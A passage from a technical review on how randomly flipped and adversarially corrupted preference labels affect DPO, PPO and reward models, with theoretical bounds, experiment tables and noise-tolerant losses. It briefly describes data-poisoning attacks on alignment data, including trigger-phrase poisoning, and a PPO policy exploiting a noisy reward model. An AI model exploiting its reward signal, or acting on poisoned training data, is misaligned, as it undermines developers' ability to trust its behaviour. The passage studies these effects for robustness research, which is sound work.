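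These multipliers on the number of labels needed do not depend on how fast error falls. Weng and colleagues describe algorithms whose error falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n when β is large. Flips then multiply the error by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so matching the error without flips still takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

### The error floor from corruption

The corrupted share α does not shrink as n grows. Suppose 60% of clean labels would favour one response, and an adversary replaces a tenth of all labels with votes against it. The observed preference is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. An uncorrupted pair with a true preference of 54% would produce the same data, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish the two cases. If the true preference is below about 56%, the same adversary can reverse the observed preference.

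With α = 0.1 and a coefficient of 5, the error floor is on the order of 0.5. If the statistical error is 0.02 at 50,000 labels, the bound is 5 × (0.02 + 0.1) = 0.6. Using 100 times as many labels cuts the statistical error to 0.002 but lowers the bound only to 0.51. Better coverage helps more because it reduces the coefficient. With a coefficient of 2, the original 50,000 labels give a bound of 0.24.

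If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the developer knows that rate, collecting 1.6 times as many labels makes up for the errors. If someone chose which labels to corrupt, or the developer cannot rule that out, the guarantee includes a loss that more labels cannot remove.

When a dataset has both random flips and deliberately corrupted labels, the error floor depends on which came first. It is proportional to α if annotators lie before a privacy system flips labels at random, and to α/(1 − 2ε) if an intruder alters the labels afterwards. The floor is higher in the second case because the learner's correction for the random flips also magnifies the intruder's changes. At ε = 0.4, an intruder who controls 2% of the labels raises the floor as much as lying annotators who control 10%.

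Weng and colleagues used a new analysis of an existing offline algorithm to lower the error floor from one proportional to √α to one proportional to α, which is ten times lower at α = 0.01. Their bound's dependence on α and ε matches known lower bounds for simpler problems, so the floor is not just a weakness of the proof. The coverage coefficient may be improvable.

### How far the offline and online bounds can be compared

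The noise terms are the same in both settings, so a given flip rate raises the statistical error by the same percentage. The absolute loss depends on the coefficient. With a statistical error of 0.02 and ε = 0.2, the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.17 if the coefficient is 5, and from 0.04 to 0.07 if it is 2. The method with the smaller coefficient therefore has the stronger robustness guarantee, but the bounds give no separate reason to think that fresh labels cope better with noise.

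Even this comparison is loose, because a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller gap. The offline theorem also uses true reward alone as its objective, while the online theorem subtracts the KL penalty for departing from the reference model. Weng and colleagues note that one kind of guarantee can often be converted into the other, but only under certain conditions. The online guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, which a developer would still have to identify.

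The main online theorem assumes an adversary who ignores what happens during training. Weng and colleagues extend the result to an adversary whose choice of labels to corrupt depends on earlier rounds, but not to one who sees the current pair and its true label before deciding whether to corrupt that label.

The bounds show how error scales with noise, but they are too loose to predict a language model's score. The full coefficients contain a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 7.4. A coverage value of 25 then makes the offline coefficient at least 37, and α = 0.1 gives a floor of 3.7, although the gap can never exceed 1.

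The guarantees also apply to modified algorithms. The offline ones add a second penalty to DPO, based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL penalty when the policy raises a response's probability far above its reference level. This penalty lets the bound depend on coverage of the best policy alone. The corruption results also need a squared loss in place of DPO's logarithmic loss, which can grow without limit on a single bad label. Weng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large at a flip rate of 38% compared three offline losses but did not test the label multipliers or the online bounds.

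### Reward models and DPO under the same corruption

Those theorems don't cover reward-model RL. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares it with DPO in linear models, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Both methods then reduce to estimating the weights by logistic regression. The adversary is stronger than the one in the offline theorem above, and can inspect the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change, up to a share α.

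Both methods again have a statistical error proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and an error floor, this time proportional to √α. The important difference is that the bound for reward-model RL depends on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison, while the bound for DPO depends on how well they cover the worst-covered policy in the class. If these coverage values are 4 and 400, DPO's bound and error floor are both about ten times as large, because the bounds scale with the square root of coverage.

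The advantage comes from pessimism, not from the reward model itself. The reward-model algorithm considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the labels and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable set. It therefore avoids responses that the data barely cover, since their reward could be low. Standard PPO maximizes a single fitted reward, and its only such safeguard is the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty gives a direct method the same dependence on a single policy without a reward model.

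If the data cover every feature direction, the floor changes from √α to α/ξ, where ξ measures the coverage of the weakest direction. The new floor is lower only when α is small enough. Under the scaling that Zhou and colleagues use, ξ is at most 1/d, where d is the number of features, so with 100 features the new floor is at least 100α.

They also improved the guarantee for a version of DPO, introduced by Chowdhury and colleagues, that corrects for a known flip rate. The earlier error bound shrank with the fourth root of the number of labels, and the new one shrinks with the square root, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels instead of sixteen times as many.

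*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a related theorem that DPO needs data covering all policies, while PPO needs only partial coverage. It attributes the difference to PPO generating its own responses, which can include good ones missing from the dataset. If the reward model is frozen, the scores of those responses still depend on the old labels.

Unlike offline theory, online theory responds to uncertainty by favouring policies that might turn out to be good, since new labels will soon show whether they are. This optimism works only if the new labels can be trusted. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025), which treats corrupted labels in both settings, has the same contrast between its offline and online objectives.

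### An adversary who watches each comparison

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) study online learning with a much more capable adversary. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, and chooses two responses. The adversary sees both responses and the true label, then decides whether to flip the label. It can flip at most C labels in T rounds.

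They measure regret, which is the total reward that the learner gives up over all rounds by not choosing the best response. With a linear reward on d features, the regret of their algorithm is of the order of

( d√T + dC ) / s

where s is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. They prove a matching lower bound for general curves, so no algorithm can avoid the term dC.

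With d = 10 and a million rounds, ordinary learning contributes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, before division by s. The adversary contributes as much at C = 1,000, or 0.1% of the labels. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the two contributions are equal at 100 flips, or 1%. A fixed percentage of flips therefore matters more, relative to ordinary learning, as training gets longer. If the adversary flips a constant share α, the average regret per round settles at a level proportional to dα, another error floor.

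The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about, because a false label has the most influence where few others can contradict it. It needs an estimate of C to set the weights. An estimate of √T leaves the order of the regret unchanged and protects against up to √T flips, but the guarantee fails if the number of flips exceeds the estimate. Di and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no algorithm can both perform near-optimally on clean labels and protect against much heavier corruption.

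For Bradley–Terry preferences with reward gaps of up to 6, s is about 0.0025, so dividing by it multiplies the regret by about 400. A refined algorithm removes this factor from the term that grows with √T, because an improving learner soon compares mostly good responses, whose rewards are close. The factor remains in the adversary's term because the adversary can save its flips for comparisons with large reward gaps. Di and colleagues tested their basic algorithm on synthetic data, not on language models.

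### Several imperfect sources of feedback

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the learner M labels per round, one from each source, which may be a person, an AI judge or a reward model. Over K rounds, each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω.

Ignoring factors for model complexity, the algorithm's regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, where K is the number of rounds, M is the number of sources, and ω is the total deviation. This bound assumes a known environment, which suits text generation because each step simply adds a token. More sources reduce the first term, which comes from chance, but not the second, which comes from bias. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50. A total deviation of 50, or an average of half a percentage point per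 round, makes the second term equally large.

Uncorrected random flips use up this budget quickly. Flipping 10% of labels moves a 90% preference to 82%, a deviation of 0.08. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to 800, far above the 50 due to chance.

The lower bound shows why averaging across sources fails. Suppose one of two actions is slightly better, but every source reports a coin toss whenever the learner compares either action with the reference. If the advantage is ω/K per round, the sources stay within their budget. The learner gets no information about which action is better, however many sources it has, and loses an amount proportional to ω.

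Treating biased labels as unbiased can lead to much higher regret. Shi, Liang and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic method that simply averages the sources has regret of order ω√K. In the example with a deviation of 50, this is 5,000 out of a possible 10,000, compared with about 100 for the algorithm that allows for bias. Regret is this high because the method comes to treat a biased estimate as reliable and keeps acting on it. This is a worst case, but it shows that fresh labels alone do not guarantee that online training will correct itself.

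### Training that stops early

The bounds for the fixed-pair methods assume that training finds the policy that best fits the labels, so they do not cover the early-stopped models that Im and Li analyse.

Im and Li represent each example by its embedding, the vector that the network computes from the text. They assume that the embeddings form two clusters. In one cluster the correct choice is response A, and in the other it is response B. Random flips then reverse some of the labels. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until ε comes near one half. With N training examples, the remaining distance from one half must be at least of the order of

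((2 + γ)/γ) · √( log N / N )

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Rearranged, and ignoring logarithms, this means that N must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The label multipliers are the same as before: 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4. For loose clusters, N also grows as 1/γ².

The decline has a different shape from the one in the suboptimality bounds, where every additional flip raises the statistical error. Here a model with plenty of well-separated data can lose almost no accuracy over a wide range of flip rates, then decline roughly in a straight line to 50% at ε = 0.5. One reason is that Im and Li count only whether the model ranks the pair correctly, so shrinking the learned gap doesn't reduce accuracy until the order changes.

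They tested the theory on synthetic clusters with between 200 and 2,000 examples, averaging 100 runs for each setting. Tighter clusters and more examples both delayed the decline in accuracy as the flip rate rose. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades. The average embeddings of the two clusters were 5.1 apart for the safety statements and 18.3 apart for the trade statements. As the theory predicts, accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the trade statements for DPO and two related losses.

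The same pattern appeared across models. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the clusters most and was the most robust, while Llama-3.2-3B separated them least and was the least robust. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separation. It does suggest that how much noise a dataset can tolerate depends partly on the model trained on it.

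Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when flip rates vary between examples, with ε as the average rate. This is plausible only if the variation is unrelated to the examples' content. Otherwise, the average can be moderate even though most labels are wrong in one group of examples, as with the annotators who favoured long answers.

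## Experiments that corrupt a fixed set of preference pairs

To measure how wrong labels affect a language model, researchers usually take a public set of preference pairs and reverse the labels on a random share of them, commonly 10% to 40%. They train one copy of the model on each version of the dataset. A judge that took no part in the flipping then compares the trained models' responses with those of the starting model or with stored answers. Everything else stays fixed, so any difference in quality between the trained models comes from the flips or from chance variation between runs.

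The reported flip rate is rarely the total error rate, because the original labels contain mistakes too. If 25% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher reverses 20% of all labels at random, some flips correct existing errors, and the total error rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%. Some pairs also carry no preference information because neither response is better, so reversing their labels makes them no more misleading. *PLC-DPO* (2026) highlights these pairs, which most noise-tolerant methods do not treat separately from clean or flipped ones.

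### How quickly DPO loses its advantage

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made an early systematic measurement of the effect of wrong labels in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preference pairs and used it as the gold reward model. A 770-million-parameter T5 model wrote eight responses to each prompt. They grouped the responses at random into four pairs, had the gold reward model label each pair, corrupted the labels and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and replying helpfully in dialogues from Anthropic's data. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained model's response above the starting model's.

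The experiments used three kinds of noise at total rates of up to 50%, with five to ten runs per setting. Random flips are equally likely for every pair. Stochastic noise follows Im and Li's model of an unsure annotator. Gaussian noise adds an independent error to each response's score before the scores are compared, much as an imperfect reward model would.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels are random, its win rate fell below one half.

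The curve is steep at high noise because of the factor 1 − 2ε, the margin by which correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Raising the noise rate from 0 to 10% reduces this factor by only a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, but raising it from 40% to 50% eliminates the remaining 0.2.

Gao and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal rates, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of their three kinds favours a particular feature of the text. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment with Pythia-2.8B in which the flips depended on length and favoured shorter responses. Once 20% of the labels were wrong in this way, Dr.DPO, which is built to tolerate noise, ranked pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. So the type of noise can change which method does best, even at the same flip rate.

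Later studies also found that flips hurt DPO, but several found a less steep decline. Nishimori and colleagues ran DPO with ten random seeds at each flip rate, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and on UltraFeedback Binarized, a set of pairs built from AI ratings. The standard deviation of the win rates across seeds was 1.0 to 1.5 points.

| Dataset | No added flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
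|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| UltraFeedback Binarized | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |

DPO lost about five points on each dataset. In a separate study with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness prompts and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness prompts. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports a larger drop at the same flip rate, 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

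These results are more consistent with the earlier curve than they seem. Most later studies stop at 40%, where its steep part begins, and a loss of three points by 30% is within the limit of ten points per step. The studies also differ in models, datasets, judges and the responses they compare against, and none isolates the reason for the gentler decline.

### Reward models and PPO on suspect labels

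The same flips damage reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets and measured how often the models scored the better response higher. They tested each model on pairs from RewardBench, a separate benchmark, and on test pairs from its training dataset if there were any.

| Training data | Test pairs | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
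| Anthropic HH | Same dataset | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Anthropic HH | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

The measured harm depends heavily on the test. Flipping 40% of the labels in Anthropic HH lowered the score by eight points on the dataset's own test pairs but by only two on RewardBench. The Skywork model's score fell by 23 points. Its developers had curated the training dataset carefully, so the flips did more damage than they would have in a dataset that already contained many errors.

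Natural errors have similar effects. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the Anthropic HH pairs, each time in a different order. On about 25% of the pairs, the models on average scored the response labelled worse above the one labelled better, even though they had trained on those labels. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4's labels matched 96% of the originals on the 500 pairs where the response labelled better outscored the other by the most, and only 16% on the 500 where it fell furthest behind. The labels that conflict with the reward models' scores are therefore suspect, but not proven wrong, because the ten models share the biases of their training data and GPT-4 has biases too.

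They then split the training data into ten equal groups by this score and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest-scoring groups did worse than random guessing on validation pairs, and reversing the labels in those groups improved them. The models trained on the next two groups had close to 50% accuracy, as one would expect from pairs with little difference in quality.

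The errors also affected PPO. With a standard reward model, the language model's KL divergence from the reference model rose rapidly and erratically late in training, and its perplexity (how improbable a text is under a language model) fluctuated. With reward models trained after reversing or softening the suspect labels, KL divergence rose steadily. Changing the reward model's loss without reversing or softening those labels did not remove the instability, which suggests that the labels caused it. GPT-4 Turbo judged the versions trained with treated labels clearly better on harmful prompts and somewhat better on ordinary requests. These runs omitted PPO's KL penalty to make differences between reward models visible, so the usual setup may be more stable.

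Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they deliberately flipped labels. They ran PPO against two reward models, one trained without added flips and the other with 30% of labels reversed. The policy trained with the noisy reward model showed the kind of exploitation that the theory predicts. It moved further from the reference model, and its gold score fell late in training. Its final win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for the policy trained with the clean reward model.

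DPO lost 1.5 to 2.5 points in the same paper, far less than this 26-point loss, but its runs had 20% of labels flipped instead of 30%. The paper does not present the two experiments as a comparison of the methods.

### DPO and reward-model RL on the same data

Few researchers have trained offline and online methods on the same altered data, and their results conflict. In the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, PPO's performance fell more than DPO's when 40% of labels were reversed.

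Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, found no clear difference. They corrupted a random 10% of the pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, trained with DPO and with PPO at β = 0.1, and scored the responses with a reward model trained on the uncorrupted pairs. Both methods performed similarly. The evidence is thin, because they present this comparison as two plots without summary figures. "Random" also refers only to how they picked the pairs. Many of their experiments add a trigger phrase to the prompts of the corrupted pairs, and a model may learn to associate reversed labels with a phrase more easily than it learns scattered errors. (Their targeted attacks, to which DPO was more vulnerable, raise a different question.)

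The largest reported gap favours reward-model RL. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested standard DPO, standard PPO and three remedies for wrong labels, using Llama 2 7B and about 12,000 single-turn pairs from Golden HH, a variant of the Anthropic data. The prefix "c" marks a loss that treats each label as only probably right, "r" marks a loss corrected for the estimated flip rate, and PerpCorrect is their method for repairing labels before training.

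| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| cDPO | 96.0% | 90.9% | 83.2% | 65.6% |
| rDPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| PerpCorrect with DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| PPO | 96.6% | 92.7% | 90.2% | 86.3% |
| cPPO | 96.2% | 93.6% | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| rPPO | 95.9% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| PerpCorrect with PPO | 96.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

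As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%, standard DPO lost 39 points and standard PPO lost 10. The standard deviations, at most 2.6 points for DPO and 4.1 for PPO, are too small to explain the difference.

But Kong and colleagues use "reward accuracy" for two different measures in the table. For DPO, it is how often the policy's own generations win against the preferred responses in the test set. For PPO, it is how often the reward model gives the preferred test response the higher score, which does not depend on what the language model writes after PPO. The PPO rows would look the same even if the policy exploited its reward model badly, as happened in the 3-billion-parameter experiment. The table is therefore good evidence that an explicit reward model can still rank pairs well after many flips, but weak evidence that PPO then produces good responses.

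The corrected losses nearly close the gap. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO reached 90.5% and rPPO 90.6%. So even if the two measures were fully comparable, much of DPO's collapse would come from how the standard loss fits wrong labels, and training without a separate reward model would not make the collapse inevitable.

PerpCorrect shows that most of the useful information remains in the data after labels are flipped. It compares the perplexity of the two responses in each pair. A model that has learned the right preferences should assign higher probability, and so lower perplexity, to the better response. If the response labelled better has much higher perplexity than the other, the label is probably flipped. An untrained model cannot make this distinction, so Kong and colleagues first train a copy of the model on about 50 pairs known to be correct. They then fit two bell curves to the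 perplexity differences, one for clean pairs and one for flipped pairs. They add the most clear-cut pairs to the training set, reversing those that look flipped, and repeat the cycle. Finally, they reverse every label whose perplexity difference falls on the flipped side of the point where the two curves cross.

With 40% of the labels flipped, the procedure raised DPO from 53.2% to 94.9%. The result depended on the number of correct pairs in the small set. In a separate test at the same flip rate, DPO reached 81.4% with 10 correct pairs, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. The procedure also doubled the total running time, from about 12 hours to about 24.

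### Poor responses with correct labels

Morimura and colleagues varied the quality of the responses and kept the labels correct, though papers sometimes cite their comparison as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to noisy data. For the high-quality dataset, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A gold reward model picked the best as the preferred response, and the rejected response was drawn at random from the other 15. For the low-quality pairs, the model wrote only two responses, and the gold model marked the better one. The mixed dataset was half high-quality pairs and half low-quality pairs.

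With a 160-million-parameter language model, DPO scored lower on the mixed dataset than on the high-quality one. PPO, using a 70-million-parameter reward model, performed about equally well on both. The two methods' overall rewards were comparable. All results are averages over five runs.

The result fits the idea that DPO does worse when it trains directly on poor text. But mixing the datasets also reduces the average difference between the two responses, because the best of 16 usually beats a random alternative by more than the better of two beats the other. DPO may have done worse because the preferred responses were weaker, because the comparisons were less informative, or both, and neither problem is the same as a wrong label.

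Their remedy, filtered DPO, follows from the first explanation. Before each pass through the data, the current model writes a new response to every prompt. If a reward model scores the new response above the pair's preferred response, filtered DPO removes the pair from training. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on the mixed dataset did about as well as standard DPO on the high-quality dataset.

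Morimura and colleagues then built a more realistic dataset in which 25% of the responses came from the Anthropic data and the model wrote the rest. With GPT-4o as judge, filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness prompts and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness prompts. The filter checks only the quality of the preferred response, so it can catch a flipped label that favors a bad response but will keep one that favors a good response over a better one.

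### The lack of larger comparisons

The largest models in these direct comparisons have about 7 billion parameters, and few comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use larger ones. Recent work on noisy labels more often compares versions of DPO with each other, or reward models with each other. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives matching corrections for reward models and DPO but does not study the choice of RL algorithm.

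A useful comparison would train DPO and PPO on the same flipped labels, tune both equally, and judge the final responses of both at every flip rate, including zero. Kong and colleagues tested several flip rates but did not judge PPO's responses, and their table omits results for unflipped data. Chowdhury and colleagues judged the final responses, but on a narrow task with a small model.

### Confounds in the existing results

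The size of the reward model can affect its accuracy more than flipped labels do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with no added flips, moving from a 3-billion to an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.5% to 71.6%. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only about two points. A study that pairs PPO with a large reward model could therefore make reward-model RL look robust to wrong labels simply because the reward model is better. None of the head-to-head comparisons varies the size of PPO's reward model at a fixed flip rate.

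To match training length, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs, because the PPO pipeline used one epoch for the reward model and another for PPO itself. But PPO's epoch uses no preference labels, so DPO saw each flipped label twice and the reward model saw it once. On Reddit summaries with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped, Liang and colleagues found that DPO generally did worse after two or three epochs than after one. If anything, then, the second epoch put DPO at a disadvantage, and DPO still did about as well as PPO.

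Two studies of β reached seemingly contradictory findings because they measured different outcomes. Gao and colleagues, who used β = 0.5 in their main experiments, measured win rate and found that raising β generally did not protect DPO and sometimes made the results worse. Higher dropout, another common safeguard against memorization, did significant harm. Win rate reflects everything the model learned, and the strong penalty from a high β suppresses useful lessons along with harmful ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made a model easier to poison. Their poisoning score measures only the planted behaviour, so a model that learns little from any label looks safe.

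An equal β does not put DPO and PPO on an equal footing either, because only DPO uses it while fitting the labels.

The learning rate may explain part of DPO's collapse on Golden HH. Kong and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003 for all the alignment methods, about 20 times the 0.0000141 that Pathmanathan and colleagues used for DPO. The settings are roughly comparable, since both groups fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. A higher rate lets each pair, including the flipped ones, change the model more. The DPO figures might fall more slowly at a lower rate, but Kong and colleagues did not test this.

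PPO is also sensitive to tuning and has more settings to tune. Besides the reward model's settings, a developer must choose the number of responses per prompt, the strength of the KL penalty, and separate learning rates for the policy and the value model, which predicts future reward. Poorly chosen settings could make PPO seem less robust to wrong labels than it is. The best settings for clean data may also be wrong for noisy data, so a fair test would retune each method at each flip rate.

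The judge can distort the results when it shares the labeller's preferences. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the same gold reward model labelled the pairs and scored the trained models. Suppose this reward model slightly overrates long answers. A model trained with DPO on its labels will learn to write longer answers and score higher for them. Randomly flipping labels weakens this tendency along with everything else the model learns. The shorter answers then lower its score, although people might prefer them.

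*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) uses one reward model, Eurus 7B, to define the true preferences, and evaluates the results both with reward-model scores and with a language model as judge. On both measures, a noise-tolerant version of DPO tended to do slightly worse than the baselines when 30% of the labels were flipped and better when 60% were. Because the two measures agree, the result is less likely to depend on one judge's quirks. At 60%, however, most labels favour the worse response, so a method can come out ahead just by learning less from them.

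Uncorrected test labels can also lead a developer to choose the reward model that has learned the most from wrong labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that their standard reward model outperformed the versions trained with treated labels on the original validation set, which contained the same kinds of error as the training data. On a validation set relabelled by GPT-4, the standard model's accuracy fluctuated and the treated versions did better overall.

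## Loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels

A corrected loss prevented most of DPO's collapse in Kong and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen such losses. Most of them change how much each preference pair influences training, and they differ in what the developer must know about the labeling errors.

Let m again be a pair's margin in favour of the response labelled better, and let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the standard DPO loss. If the label were reversed, the loss would be L(−m), which equals L(m) + m.

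### Smoothing labels or correcting for the flip rate

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed treating every label as only probably right. His conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its opposite:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = L(m) + εm

The extra term εm penalizes confidence. The loss on a single pair is lowest when the margin m equals log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Training pushes larger margins back down, even if the label is right.

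Smoothing therefore limits memorization, but it adds to the shrinkage that flips cause, because on average it has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time. In the earlier example, annotators favour a response 90% of the time, and flips at ε = 0.2 reduce this to 74%. Smoothing at the same rate reduces it again, to 64%. The learned gap drops from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the true gap of 2.20.

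Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it, and call the result robust DPO (rDPO):

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this is unbiased, let m be the margin in favour of the response that the clean label marks as better. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the formula applies as written. With probability ε the label is wrong, and m and −m change places. The average is

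[ (1 − ε)² L(m) − ε(1 − ε) L(−m) + ε(1 − ε) L(−m) − ε² L(m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The two L(−m) terms cancel. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the remaining terms simplify to L(m), the loss on the clean label. With enough data, the learned gap in the example returns to 2.20.

That holds on average, but most pairs have only one label. At ε = 0.2, the corrected loss on a single pair is L(m) − m/3, which keeps falling as the margin m grows. At a margin of 10, the standard loss is almost zero and the corrected loss is −3.3; at 20, the corrected loss is −6.7. A large model can therefore keep lowering its training loss by memorizing each label, including the wrong ones. The correction also makes the loss noisier. By Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula, random flips at a margin of 3 add a standard deviation of 2.0 at ε = 0.2 and 7.3 at ε = 0.4.

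The developer must also supply ε. If the true rate in the example is 20%, assuming 10% gives a learned gap of 1.39, while assuming 30% makes the gap grow without limit, because a 30% flip rate could never leave 74% of the labels on one side. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where nobody knows the true rate, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, though those pairs also contain label errors.

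Results reported under the name rDPO need checking because the name may refer to different losses. Liang and colleagues and *Learning Where It Matters* both describe rDPO as label smoothing, although rDPO and label smoothing push the margin in opposite directions. *PLC-DPO* credits its rDPO baseline to a paper on length bias, so that baseline may be a different method. Where a paper prints its formula, a plus sign in front of ε L(−m) means smoothing and a minus sign means correction.

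### Putting the flip rate into the likelihood

A third use of ε is to write down the probability of the label that the annotator actually gave, flips included:

likelihood loss = −log[ (1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m) ]

Chowdhury and colleagues derive this likelihood loss but set it aside because its average over label flips differs from the loss on clean labels. The smoothed loss is an upper bound on the likelihood loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the likelihood loss still has the same minimizer as the clean loss, provided that the flip probabilities are right.

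It also behaves better on single pairs, because at ε = 0.2 the loss for each pair stays between 0.22 and 1.61, so no label can dominate the total. The table below shows how strongly a pair affects training when the model already favours the better response by a margin of 3. A negative weight means that training on the pair reduces the labelled response's margin. The last two rows show two losses described next, the sigmoid loss, which is bounded, and ROPO, which is unbounded because it adds the sigmoid loss to the standard loss.

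| Loss (ε = 0.2 where needed) | Weight if the label is right | Weight if the label is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Smoothed (cDPO) | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Unbiased correction (rDPO) | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| Likelihood with flip rate | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ROPO with α = 14 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

In the rDPO row, both flipped and correct labels pull harder than under standard DPO. With 20% flips, the net pull is 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 1.29, or about 0.05, which is what clean labels would give under standard DPO.

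### Bounded and symmetric losses

Some losses need no estimate of ε. Call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K. Under random flips its average is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

Suppose a loss ℓ satisfies ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K for every margin m, where K is a constant. Flipping each label with probability ε then multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds εK, so the best m stays the same for every ε below ½. The sigmoid loss ℓ(m) = σ(−m) meets this condition with K = 1. DPO's logarithmic loss L does not, because L(m) + L(−m) grows with the size of the margin.

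*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) on this property. It is the journal version of the paper that the ranking theorem above comes from, and it reports that SymPO matches or beats existing robust methods when noise is high.

However, a symmetric loss discards information about how strong a preference is. Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid loss drives the model's prediction to certainty whenever the true preference probability exceeds 50%, so preferences of 51% and 99% lead to the same prediction. The loss also has a tiny gradient on any pair that the model gets confidently wrong, so the model corrects these mistakes slowly.

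Their method, ROPO, therefore keeps a small part of the standard loss:

ROPO loss = 4α/(1 + α)² · [ L(m) + α σ(−m) ]

Most of the experiments use α = 14. With that value and a margin of 3, a flipped pair has 2.3 times the weight of a clean one, compared with 20 times under standard DPO. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the flipped pairs then supply 21% of the total weight instead of 69%.

Partway through training, ROPO also drops the pairs with the highest losses, usually a fifth of the dataset. On Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in the top fifth by ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% in the top fifth by the standard loss. The current model then writes new responses to the prompt of each dropped pair. ROPO labels both original responses as better than any new one, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss. This brings new text into training on fixed pairs, but no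 annotator or judge checks it.

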